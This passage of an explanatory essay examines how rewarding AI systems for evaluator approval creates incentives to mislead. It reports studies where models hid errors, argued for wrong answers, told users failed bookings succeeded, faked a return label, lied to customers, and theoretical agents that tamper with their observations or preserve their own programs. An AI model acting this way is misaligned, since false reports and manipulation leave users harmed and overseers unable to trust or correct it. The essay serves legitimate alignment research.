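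Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the modified version found it in three of the four settings. But Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second CUDA setting to luck, because their theory doesn't guarantee success there.

The third row also shows that the definition of overjustification is oddly broad, covering more than the doctoral student's kind of mistake. An agent that stops after Python inflates its apparent return, because the evaluator assumes that NumPy is probably there. It also overjustifies by the formal definition, because she slightly underestimates quiet successes and never underestimates an agent that stopped. Yet this agent has just done less work and hasn't given anything up to prove what it did.

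### What the evaluator's choices leave open

The modified version failed in the first CUDA setting because the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so we can infer from her choices only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

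Suppose she thinks that one success in five came from an agent that was set to hide errors. She values every success at 10. If she instead valued those successes at 50 and all the others at 0, the average would still be 0.2 × 50 = 10, and she would make the same choices. A learning program with a perfect model of her beliefs could still infer the second set of values, and an agent trained on them would hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the *ambiguity*. More data of the same kind can't remove it. In one of their examples, some of the values that fit the evaluator's choices lead to even worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

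The NumPy task has no such ambiguity. Python is worth 1 and NumPy another 5, so a quiet success is worth 6. If the evaluator thinks that a silent log is 90 per cent likely to be a quiet success, she values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. The program can work out what Python is worth by comparing her reactions to failed NumPy installations with and without Python. It also has the 90 per cent figure, so it can calculate that a quiet success is worth (5.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 6.

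Nobody would know the evaluator's beliefs this precisely. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about her beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her values. But the size of the resulting mistake depends on the case. If her real figure is 90 per cent and the learning program assumes 85, it estimates the value of a quiet success at about 6.3, which is close to the true value. If her real figure is 10 per cent and the program assumes 5, the estimate is 11, nearly twice the true value. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a related result for mistakes in the program's beliefs about its environment.

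### An evaluator who knows the policy

The gap between J and J_obs disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy, understands the environment and reasons correctly. Suppose CUDA succeeds half the time and the agent hides errors. An evaluator who knows this policy can tell that a silent log always means a hidden failure, so she values it at −5 and a success at 11. The average is 3, which is the policy's true return. Honest logging scores higher, at 3.5.

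This works because each log's apparent value is now the average true value of the attempts that really produce it. She may still overrate one attempt and underrate another, but over many attempts the errors cancel out. She could even rate the policy correctly without looking at any logs, by calculating its expected return.

The investors in Stein's model aren't fooled either, but they can't see when an individual manager changes behavior. Here the evaluator learns of any change in the agent's policy at once and reinterprets the same log in light of it, so the agent gains nothing by inflating its apparent performance.

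*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result about people working with an AI assistant. Someone who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even if the assistant interferes with what she sees. Interference makes her less certain but doesn't bias her. If training keeps changing the policy, knowing the initial policy and the rule for updating it is enough.

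They also show that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person should sometimes withhold information. For instance, the person may make more mistakes when she has all the details than when she has a simpler choice. So an agent that hides something isn't necessarily pursuing a bad objective. But no evaluator knows a large AI model's policy exactly, and one who did would have little need to watch what it does.

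### Modelling beliefs in more realistic cases

Lang and colleagues' evaluator assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events, which is unrealistic for anything more complicated than a short log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The evaluator's rating depends on which features she believes are present and how much she values each.

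Suppose an evaluator values valid code at 4 and a vulnerability at −10. She overlooks the vulnerability in one piece of valid code and rates the code 4. If she never notices a vulnerability in anything she rates, her ratings would be the same if she loved vulnerabilities. Now suppose she notices the vulnerability in a second piece of valid code and rates that code −6. The difference between the two ratings shows that she values a vulnerability at −10. A learning program that knows she missed a vulnerability in the first piece can then value that piece at −6 too, although she rated it 4.

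The evaluator can therefore make mistakes without misleading the program, as long as she notices each kind of problem at least some of the time. The method doesn't help with problems she could never recognise.

The program also needs information about her beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that it can use a richer set of concepts than hers if that set can express any values and ratings she might have, and if her ratings leave no ambiguity when interpreted in those concepts. They suggest taking the concepts from the internal workings of a capable AI model. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, they would prompt that model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal and leave testing it to others.

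A model of the evaluator's beliefs might also go out of date. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between videos of a simulated self-driving car driving fast or cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. With 46 people in each group, those who saw the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the car drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video beforehand. The experiment concerned beliefs about what the car *could* do, not about what it had done out of sight, so it doesn't directly test Lang and colleagues' model. But it suggests that what evaluators see beforehand can change their feedback. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a representative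 sample of the agent's behaviour, and warn that leaving out its failures would be manipulation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, doubt that anyone can specify an evaluator's beliefs by hand for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second AI model to read the full record of what the agent did and point out deception. A third model checks these accusations, and the agent loses points for each one the checker upholds. They prove that deceiving the evaluator no longer benefits the agent if the checker is accurate enough and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. In tests with small language models, the method reduced deception more than the alternatives they tried. But it requires a complete record of the agent's actions, so it wouldn't have helped Nadia, who had only Piotr's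 messages.

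## What happens when people and AI systems are rewarded for reported satisfaction

Piotr is imaginary, and the agent that hid its CUDA errors worked for a simulated evaluator. With real ratings, it's often harder to say what went wrong. The rater may be mistaken, as Nadia would be if she took hard pruning for neglect. Someone may have misled the rater without realising it, like the gardener who never looks closely at the leaves. Or someone may have deceived the rater, which in the ordinary sense means trying to gain something by giving an impression they had reason to know was false. Even clear deception may have some cause other than a reward for good ratings.

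### Students and patients

Students want to learn, and universities often ask them whether they have. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) checked such answers against test scores. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. In one class, the first group tried to solve problems together before the instructor showed them the solutions, while the second group listened to a polished lecture that went straight to the same solutions. In the next class, the groups swapped. Both kinds of class used the same slides and handouts.

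After each class, the students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test, written by a researcher who hadn't seen the teaching materials. When students had worked on the problems themselves, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Those differences would move an average student to roughly the 68th percentile on the test and the 29th in felt learning.

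Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the effort of solving problems for a sign of poor learning, and that a fluent lecture made the material seem easier than it was. Nobody deceived the students into this error. But a department that paid its teachers according to these ratings would pay more for the lectures. The teachers wouldn't have to understand why their ratings had gone up, any more than Nadia's gardeners would. Student dissatisfaction may already push teachers towards lecturing, since about a third of instructors who try active teaching go back to lectures, many citing student complaints.

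The experiment covered only two classes in each course. The students took the tests immediately, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later. Over a whole semester, students may come to see the value of the harder method.

In medicine, patients who report more satisfaction with their care may not live longer. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. The survey asked how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and how they rated their care overall. The researchers also tracked deaths among 36,428 of them over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter had a 26 per cent higher risk of dying than the least satisfied quarter (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent), after adjusting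 for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care. The most satisfied patients also spent about 9 per cent more on health care in the following year.

One explanation is that patients ask for treatments with little benefit and some risk, and doctors keep them happy by agreeing. Another is that sicker people, who are more likely to die, depend more on their doctors and so appreciate them more. But the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and the association between satisfaction and death grew to 44 per cent when the researchers left out patients in poor health with several chronic diseases. Still, the study was observational, and a survey can't measure every difference between patients.

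Even if the first explanation is right, the patients may have answered accurately. Most of the questions were about how doctors talked to them, not about their health, and a doctor can listen carefully and then prescribe something harmful.

Neither study varied what anyone earned from good ratings, but Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research on pay. It found that doctors whose income depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order services such as advanced scans for acute lower back pain, which usually do little good. Whether this involves deception depends on what the doctor says. A doctor who orders the scan because the patient insists, but admits that it probably won't help, isn't deceiving anyone. Doctors can also keep patients satisfied by taking their concerns seriously without granting every request, but this requires longer appointments, and ordering the scan may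 take less time.

### Life satisfaction as a policy goal

Some governments now want to judge policies by how satisfied people are with their lives. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) reports that the UK Treasury has approved the use of well-being in appraising public spending, with life satisfaction as the main measure. In surveys, people are usually asked to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, applying their own standards. Answering takes about half a minute, while one detailed method of measuring how people felt during the previous day takes about forty minutes.

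One drawback of letting people apply their own standards is that they can change them. Plant imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters in life is having studied some philosophy. He has, so he concludes that his life couldn't be better. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, and concludes that his life couldn't be worse. If well-being is how well you judge your life to be going, his has dropped overnight from the highest possible level to the lowest, although only his opinion has changed.

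You could also easily reach maximum satisfaction by lowering your standards until your present life met them. Plant's earlier draft, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, applies this to policy. Governments usually try to find and provide things that make people more satisfied, such as better health or higher incomes. If satisfaction is all that matters, they could instead encourage people to rate their existing lives more highly.

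A defender of the theory could require the judgement to be sincere. Plant replies that someone's life could then go badly because of a belief they have tried to give up. For example, a gay man might still believe, because of his religious upbringing, that his relationships are wrong, even though he wishes he didn't.

Sumner's requirement that happiness not depend on false information doesn't help either, because a person can lower her standards without believing anything false. She can report her satisfaction honestly, and a government can persuade her to expect less without telling her anything untrue. She is like Ines, who after taking the pill wants only to have made an honest effort. An official whose budget depends on life satisfaction could therefore secure funding without improving anyone's circumstances or deceiving anyone.

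This is an objection to the theory that satisfaction *is* well-being, and Plant accepts that the surveys are useful. Most people can't change their standards at will, but they do adapt to their circumstances, so a rise in the average score could mean that their lives have improved or that they expect less.

The economist Bruno Frey and his co-author Alois Stutzer argued in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007) that a government would have an incentive to manipulate an official happiness index once it made the index its goal. Citizens would also have a reason to misreport if they thought their answers would influence policy. Someone who wants more money for local hospitals might call herself miserable when she isn't. Happiness surveys may be fairly reliable now partly because so little depends on them. Frey and Stutzer's warning is a prediction from incentives, so it doesn't show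 how much manipulation there would be. It concerns deliberate misreporting, which Plant's objection doesn't require.

### Early experiments with training on approval

It's hard to separate the effect of a reward on people from everything else that shapes their behavior, but researchers can train an AI model on approval and compare it with the same model before training.

In a well-known early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people to choose between short video clips. OpenAI's account of the work, *Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators saw a flat picture and couldn't judge depth. Adding visual cues for depth solved the problem.

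Training on approval clearly caused this, because the program learned from the evaluators' choices. The result also fits the definition of deceptive inflation. But the program had no model of the people watching. It moved the hand in various ways, people preferred some of the clips, and it learned to produce more like them. So although the hand's position misled the evaluators, this wasn't deception in the ordinary sense.

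Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect in language models (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They used standard RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

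The trained models had become better at arguing for wrong answers, sometimes with selective or invented evidence. Some of their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The researchers hadn't intended any of this. Comparing the same models before and after training gives good evidence that the training caused these changes, at least when evaluators have only a few minutes. The outputs were certainly misleading, but it's less clear that they were deceptive in the ordinary sense, because a model that argues well for a wrong answer may not have had the right answer.

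*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, including a booking assistant. When the booking system returned an error, the assistant had the right information but learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. The user, who hadn't yet tried to travel, gave it good feedback.

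The reward for approval produced this behaviour, which is close to Piotr's letter about the roses. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Using another AI model to filter out bad responses during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The main limitation is that the users were simulated and the researchers decided how susceptible they were. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can teach a model to deceive, but not how often it does so with real people.

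In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users in trials seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

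People can give flattery a thumbs-up without believing it, so the ratings alone don't show how many users had false beliefs. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to mislead them. OpenAI thought that training on user ratings had contributed to the flattery, but it had made several changes at once, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

### Misleading reports from the models of 2026

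More recent studies mostly test agents, AI models that carry out tasks using other software. The user often sees only the agent's final report, as Nadia saw only Piotr's letters.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music applications. Each of the 477 tasks put the agent under some pressure, such as a notice from someone in authority, a corrupted file or a limit on the number of searches. The agent could always respond honestly, if only by admitting failure. An AI judge then compared what the agent told the user with the record of what it had done.

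In one task, agents had to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, named it after the original label, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues didn't train anything on that score, but a developer who did would be rewarding the agent for faking the label.

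The judge found misleading reports in about 10 per cent of the runs on which it reached a verdict. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 and 1.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 414 misleading reports that the judge could classify, 343 contained an outright falsehood, 69 left something out and 2 were evasive, even though omissions are safer for an agent than lies. Omissions may be harder for a judge to recognise, but many of the falsehoods were crude. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, used up its searches without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone.

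The judge considers only what the agent had observed and what it then reported, so these rates measure misleading reports. Some of those reports may be deception in the fuller sense, but the judge doesn't assess intent. The rates also don't show how much of the problem was due to the pressure. In a follow-up, the researchers took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after receiving an authority notice at the start, and delayed the notice by two turns. The model then misled the user in only 12 of 23 runs. But some fall was likely even if the delay had no effect, because the researchers chose tasks in which the model had already given a misleading report.

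*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviour with and without an inducement more directly. Each of its 1,532 tasks had two versions that differed only in whether the instructions included a reason to deceive: a reward, a threat, a lack of checks or a conflict between goals. Across nine models, adding a reason raised the average rate of deception from 10 to 51 per cent in tasks that involved reporting the results of using tools, from 10 to 37 per cent in coding tasks, and from 31 to 87 per cent in long tasks with several stages. In the tool tasks, the prospect of a reward had a larger effect than the other reasons on eight of the nine models.

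Because each agent was given the relevant facts, these results are better evidence of deception than a wrong answer would be. The paired design also shows that the inducements affected the results. But the rewards were only described in the instructions, not used to train the models. A model might deceive for a described reward because it was trained on approval, because it imitates people in similar situations, or because it treats the reward as a hint about what the user wants.

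Claude Opus 5 deceived less when Xu and colleagues combined several inducements in the same task. It deceived in 59 per cent of cases with a reward alone and in 19 per cent with all four inducements, while its explicit refusals rose from 24 to 57 per cent. Combining the inducements seems to have made the attempt to elicit deception easier to recognise. They tested only one model this way and always added the inducements in the same order.

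The two sets of tests also disagree sharply about particular models:

| Model | Misleading reports under pressure (Zhang and colleagues) | Deception in long tasks, no inducement (Xu and colleagues) | Deception in long tasks, with inducement (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | 1.5% | 48% |

Claude Opus 5 appears to be the more honest model in the first column and the less honest one in the second. The tasks, the judges and the judges' instructions all differed, so the figures are more useful for comparing conditions within one study than for estimating how often a model deceives people in general.

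Developers find related problems in their own tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an omission misleads a user who assumes the report is complete, though it isn't necessarily deceptive. The results don't show that training on approval caused the increase in omissions. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

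### An experiment that rewarded the outcome and found no clear rise in lying

The evidence on the other side includes *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), which tested whether AI customer service agents would lie to customers when the truth would cost the company money. In one case, a customer closing her account is entitled to a refund to her card, but the company would prefer to give her store credit.

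The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and counted a case only if the model answered correctly, so a later false denial was unlikely to be a mistake. The model then acted as an agent talking to a simulated customer, under one of three sets of instructions. The first was to follow the policy accurately, the second described the company's interest without mentioning lying, and the third was to lie.

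When the instructions made accurate service the goal, none of the models for which the paper gives figures lied in more than about 2 per cent of cases. When the instructions included the company's interest, the 18 models lied in about 24 per cent of cases on average. This is deception in a fairly full sense, and the incentive caused it. But three models never lied even then, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its cases. The incentive was also obvious. In the refund case, the agent's instructions were to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation", which some models may have read as permission to lie.

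Among the 11 models that lied most, the agents lied about 38 per cent of the time both to customers who started out trusting and to those who started out suspicious, even though suspicious customers detected 72 per cent of the lies and trusting ones only 32 per cent. If the agents were weighing the chance of getting caught, as Piotr did, they should have lied more to trusting customers, unless they couldn't tell how trusting a customer was before they lied.

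Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see whether rewards would change how often it lied. In some runs they rewarded it when the company got the outcome it preferred, and in others when the customer got what she was owed. They also tried rewarding the lies themselves, as identified by an AI judge. The untrained model lied in about half of the test dialogues. The table shows the change in percentage points after training:

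| What the training rewarded | Training method | Change in lying | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's preferred outcome | Imitating its own successful attempts | +1 | −8 to +9 |
| The company's preferred outcome | Learning from pairs of better and worse attempts | 0 | −8 to +8 |
| The company's preferred outcome | Scoring new dialogues during training | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Lying | Imitating its own successful attempts | +5 | −4 to +13 |
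| Lying | Learning from pairs of better and worse attempts | +8 | −1 to +15 |
| The outcome owed to the customer | Imitating its own successful attempts | −11 | −18 to −3 |

Rewarding the company's outcome produced no clear rise in lying, and the intervals make a rise of more than about 10 points unlikely. The only clear change was the fall in lying in the last row. So a reward that favours a dishonest party doesn't automatically make a model more dishonest, and rewarding it for giving people what they are owed can make it more honest.

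Even when training rewarded lying directly, the rise in lying wasn't statistically clear, so the training may have been too weak to show the effect of a less direct reward. It was short and changed only a small set of added parameters. The untrained model had also reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10 per cent of its attempts, which left few successes to imitate. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed similarly small changes, but the researchers tested it on too few dialogues to support a firm conclusion.

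There is also a simpler reason why rewarding the company's outcome might not encourage lying. The agent could issue store credit without the customer's agreement, and its score depended only on which action it took, so it gained nothing by lying. In the experiments by Wen and by Williams, the score depended on approval, which a false impression could raise. The customer service study is therefore good evidence that a conflict of interest in training needn't increase lying, but it didn't test what happens when the customer's own rating decides the reward.

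## Objectives about the world, and whether they remove the incentive

In the customer service study, rewarding the model for giving customers what the company owed them made it lie less. The researchers could reward this because they had set up the cases and knew the right outcome for each customer. Similarly, the obvious fix in Piotr's case is to pay him for live roses, whatever Nadia believes.

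Any repair has to remove a premise of the argument that Piotr can gain by lying, and this one makes his score independent of what Nadia believes or reports. With a machine, though, someone has to write "live roses" into its objective, and an objective can sound as if it's about the world when it isn't.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to change anything it is about to observe. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it:

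- A *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises a reward signal, which is part of what it observes. It sets the box to show the maximum reward.
- A *goal-seeking agent* tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, but its designers have defined the goal in terms of observations. It has the box produce the observations that count as success.
- A *prediction-seeking agent* tries to predict what it will observe next. It has the box produce something easy to predict.
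- A *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to learn as much as it can about its environment. It doesn't use the box all the time, because it learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself.

The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive, because its designers might think they had given it a goal in the world. In Ring and Orseau's model, each extra step the agent takes to succeed halves the value of success. If real success takes four steps and faking it takes one, faking is worth eight times as much, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only slightly more than one in eight.

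Piotr deceives Nadia, whereas these agents tamper with their own evidence. The reinforcement-learning agent can do this without deceiving itself, because it can alter the reward and leave the rest of its observations accurate. It is like the scientist who takes Stock's pill and knows that she has discovered nothing. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they are closer to the person in Nozick's tank.

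An agent that has fixed its own reward at the maximum may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. There, a reinforcement-learning agent with the box can gain only more time at the maximum reward. They argue that, in a simple version of this case, its best actions are exactly those of an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact.

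### Objectives defined on a model of the world

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that treat their observations as evidence about what people value and then try to bring that about. Bill Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposed defining the objective on the agent's model of its environment. Suppose a gardening robot considers showing itself old footage of healthy roses. Its model predicts that it will see blooms but that the roses will be dead. The plan scores badly because the objective concerns the roses in the model, not the footage.

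This removes the robot's reason to fool itself, and its reason to fool Nadia as long as her opinion isn't part of the objective. But the model has to be accurate. Hibbard accepts this, and replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems. He gives the example that if he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

That reply is fair for ordinary mistakes, but a model can predict everything the robot will see without containing anything that matches what Nadia cares about. Dewey's agents have a related difficulty, because someone has to tell them what counts as evidence of people's values. If an agent takes five stars to mean that Nadia has what she wants, and she gives five stars to a gardener who begs for them, the agent will conclude that she doesn't mind dead roses.

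### Finding what people value in a machine's model

People value things, such as trees and other people's happiness, as they appear in their own picture of the world. These things are *latent variables*, parts of a model that people infer from what they see and hear but don't observe directly. A machine with a different model has to work out which of its own variables, if any, correspond to them. John Wentworth calls this *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

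Wentworth wants his values to be satisfied, not just to think they are. He would like someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if he never finds out. This is the same kind of wish as Parfit's about the stranger. But suppose he also wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, a machine can't satisfy that wish as he understands it, and it isn't obvious what the machine should do instead.

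Roses do exist, but they raise a milder form of the problem. Many garden roses are one variety grafted onto the roots of another. If frost kills the upper part and the roots send up new shoots, the plant is alive but will produce different flowers. A robot that tracks living tissue would count this as success. Nadia might not, and if she has never heard of grafting, she has never had to decide whether it counts. Like Millie's wish for milk, her wish for live roses leaves out details that turn out to matter.

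Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. If the pictures don't show it, he'll rank that world as highly as one without it. If they show it only when the news covers it, the AI may learn that he wants genocides to stay out of the news. The AI could ask him to rank its possible actions instead, but then he'd have to predict their consequences. The AI would learn even less from his own choices, which can't show how much he values the happiness of people he will never affect.

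Today's language models are good at inferring what people mean, and one could probably predict what Nadia would say about grafted roses. This makes the right variable easier to find, but it doesn't make the model pursue it. A model can correctly infer that she wants her father's roses and still aim at whatever earned good ratings in training. If the raters couldn't see the grave, their ratings reflected what they believed about it, so the objective again depends on their beliefs.

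### Asking the system what it knows

Nadia could instead leave the robot's objective unchanged and ask it whether the photographs are genuine. If it always answers honestly, it can no longer make her believe that the roses are alive by faking a photograph, so it can't change her belief without doing the work. However, it is hard to get honest answers to questions she can't check.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan whose footage looks best to them. Some plans stop thieves, while others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People can't tell which are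 which because the plans are too complicated to follow.

But to predict what a hacked camera will show, the system has to represent the hacking somewhere in its calculations. The developers could therefore add a *reporter*, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions. They would train it on cases where they're sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious.

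Two quite different reporters would get every training question right. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out. If the system represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and says whether that point is in the vault or in a thief's bag. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan, and says that. Suppose someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault:

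| What happened | Can the developers check? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it and tampered clumsily with the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and tampered skilfully with the camera | No | "No" | "Yes" |

More training on cases the developers can check doesn't separate the two, because their answers differ only in cases the developers can't check. If the developers sometimes mark a wrong answer as right, training favours the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes. With a human simulator as the reporter, the system can again get approval for a plan by tampering with the camera.

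Adding more cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think adding them is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system supposed to guard it.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one approach that uses pairs of situations with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator should answer the same way in both, so the developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what happened. But a reporter could pass this test by saying "yes" when the diamond is safe and "yes, certainly" when it's gone.

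### Where this work stands in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, but the problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training method that depends only on feedback about how an agent behaves can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict can do just as well in training as an honest one, so the feedback doesn't distinguish between them.

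The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training usually produces human simulators. Honest reporters could be much more common even if the theorem is true. It also doesn't cover methods that look at how an agent arrives at its answers.

Some evidence suggests that models have knowledge they don't always express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about what is true from a model's internal activity. The paper's own method trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will then answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This may well improve the answers, but the model could instead learn to answer for a better-informed person who still can't see behind the camera, and the training alone can't rule that out.

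The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on what happens inside the model. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim of distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to. The predicted footage shows a diamond in both cases, but for different reasons.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes a more general version of this plan. ARC wants to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour in enough detail to predict when that behaviour will change. For example, a network might give truthful answers only on inputs it classifies as part of training. Christiano is fairly confident that such explanations exist. The plan also assumes that finding them won't be much harder than training the network was, and he gives that less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of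 achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that there is no obvious reason for an explanation of a model's performance in training to include a hidden plan that doesn't affect that performance. The method would have to pick out the plan while ignoring many other details that also make no difference. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, but didn't claim that critics would find them comforting.

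### Asking for ratings after the outcome is known

Evaluators could also delay their ratings until they know how things turned out. A lie discovered by then no longer improves the rating, so this repair, too, prevents the agent from using such lies to gain approval without doing the work.

Waiting for real consequences can be slow, and sometimes harmful to the people who suffer them, so *RLHS*, by Liang and colleagues, simulates them. Its main example is a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products, while the customer can't see those features. After the conversation, the customer decides whether to buy something. An AI model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that her new television lacks the 8K resolution she needed. The evaluator rates the assistant only after this simulation.

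The assistant must not be able to influence the simulation by talking up the product, so the simulating model doesn't see the conversation. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. In one set of tests, ordinary training on immediate ratings left customers with an average benefit of −0.71, on a scale where −1 means buying something unsuitable, 0 means buying nothing and 1 means getting the cheapest suitable product. Training on simulated outcomes raised the average to 0.18. When the assistant's own, weaker model ran the simulation, the average was still 0.12.

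Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two assistants. These people rated the assistant after the conversation, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again:

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
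| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of people who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served people better. Only the other rows show large differences, and these are statistically clear.

But people took part only in the final test, while another AI model provided the ratings for training. Both assistants were small models that are now old. The outcomes, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, were also unusually easy to judge. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would have had no reason to mark down an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase.

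The method also has trouble with consequences that take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks quickly as the evaluator sees further ahead, but the proof assumes that later consequences count for less. If each month counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, an evaluator who sees a year ahead misses about a quarter of the total weight, and one who sees two years ahead misses about 7 per cent. Nadia cares as much about how the roses do in ten years as about how they do now, and since she isn't going back, she may never find out.

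### Weighing honesty or forbidding deception

Paying Piotr for live roses doesn't always remove his reason to lie, because a lie can keep the roses alive. Suppose they have a disease that will kill them unless he cuts them almost to the ground, and he needs Nadia's permission to do it. If he explains this honestly, there's a 60 per cent chance she'll agree. If he tells her it's a light trim, she'll certainly agree. Live roses are worth 10 and dead ones −10, so honesty is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average and the lie is worth 10.

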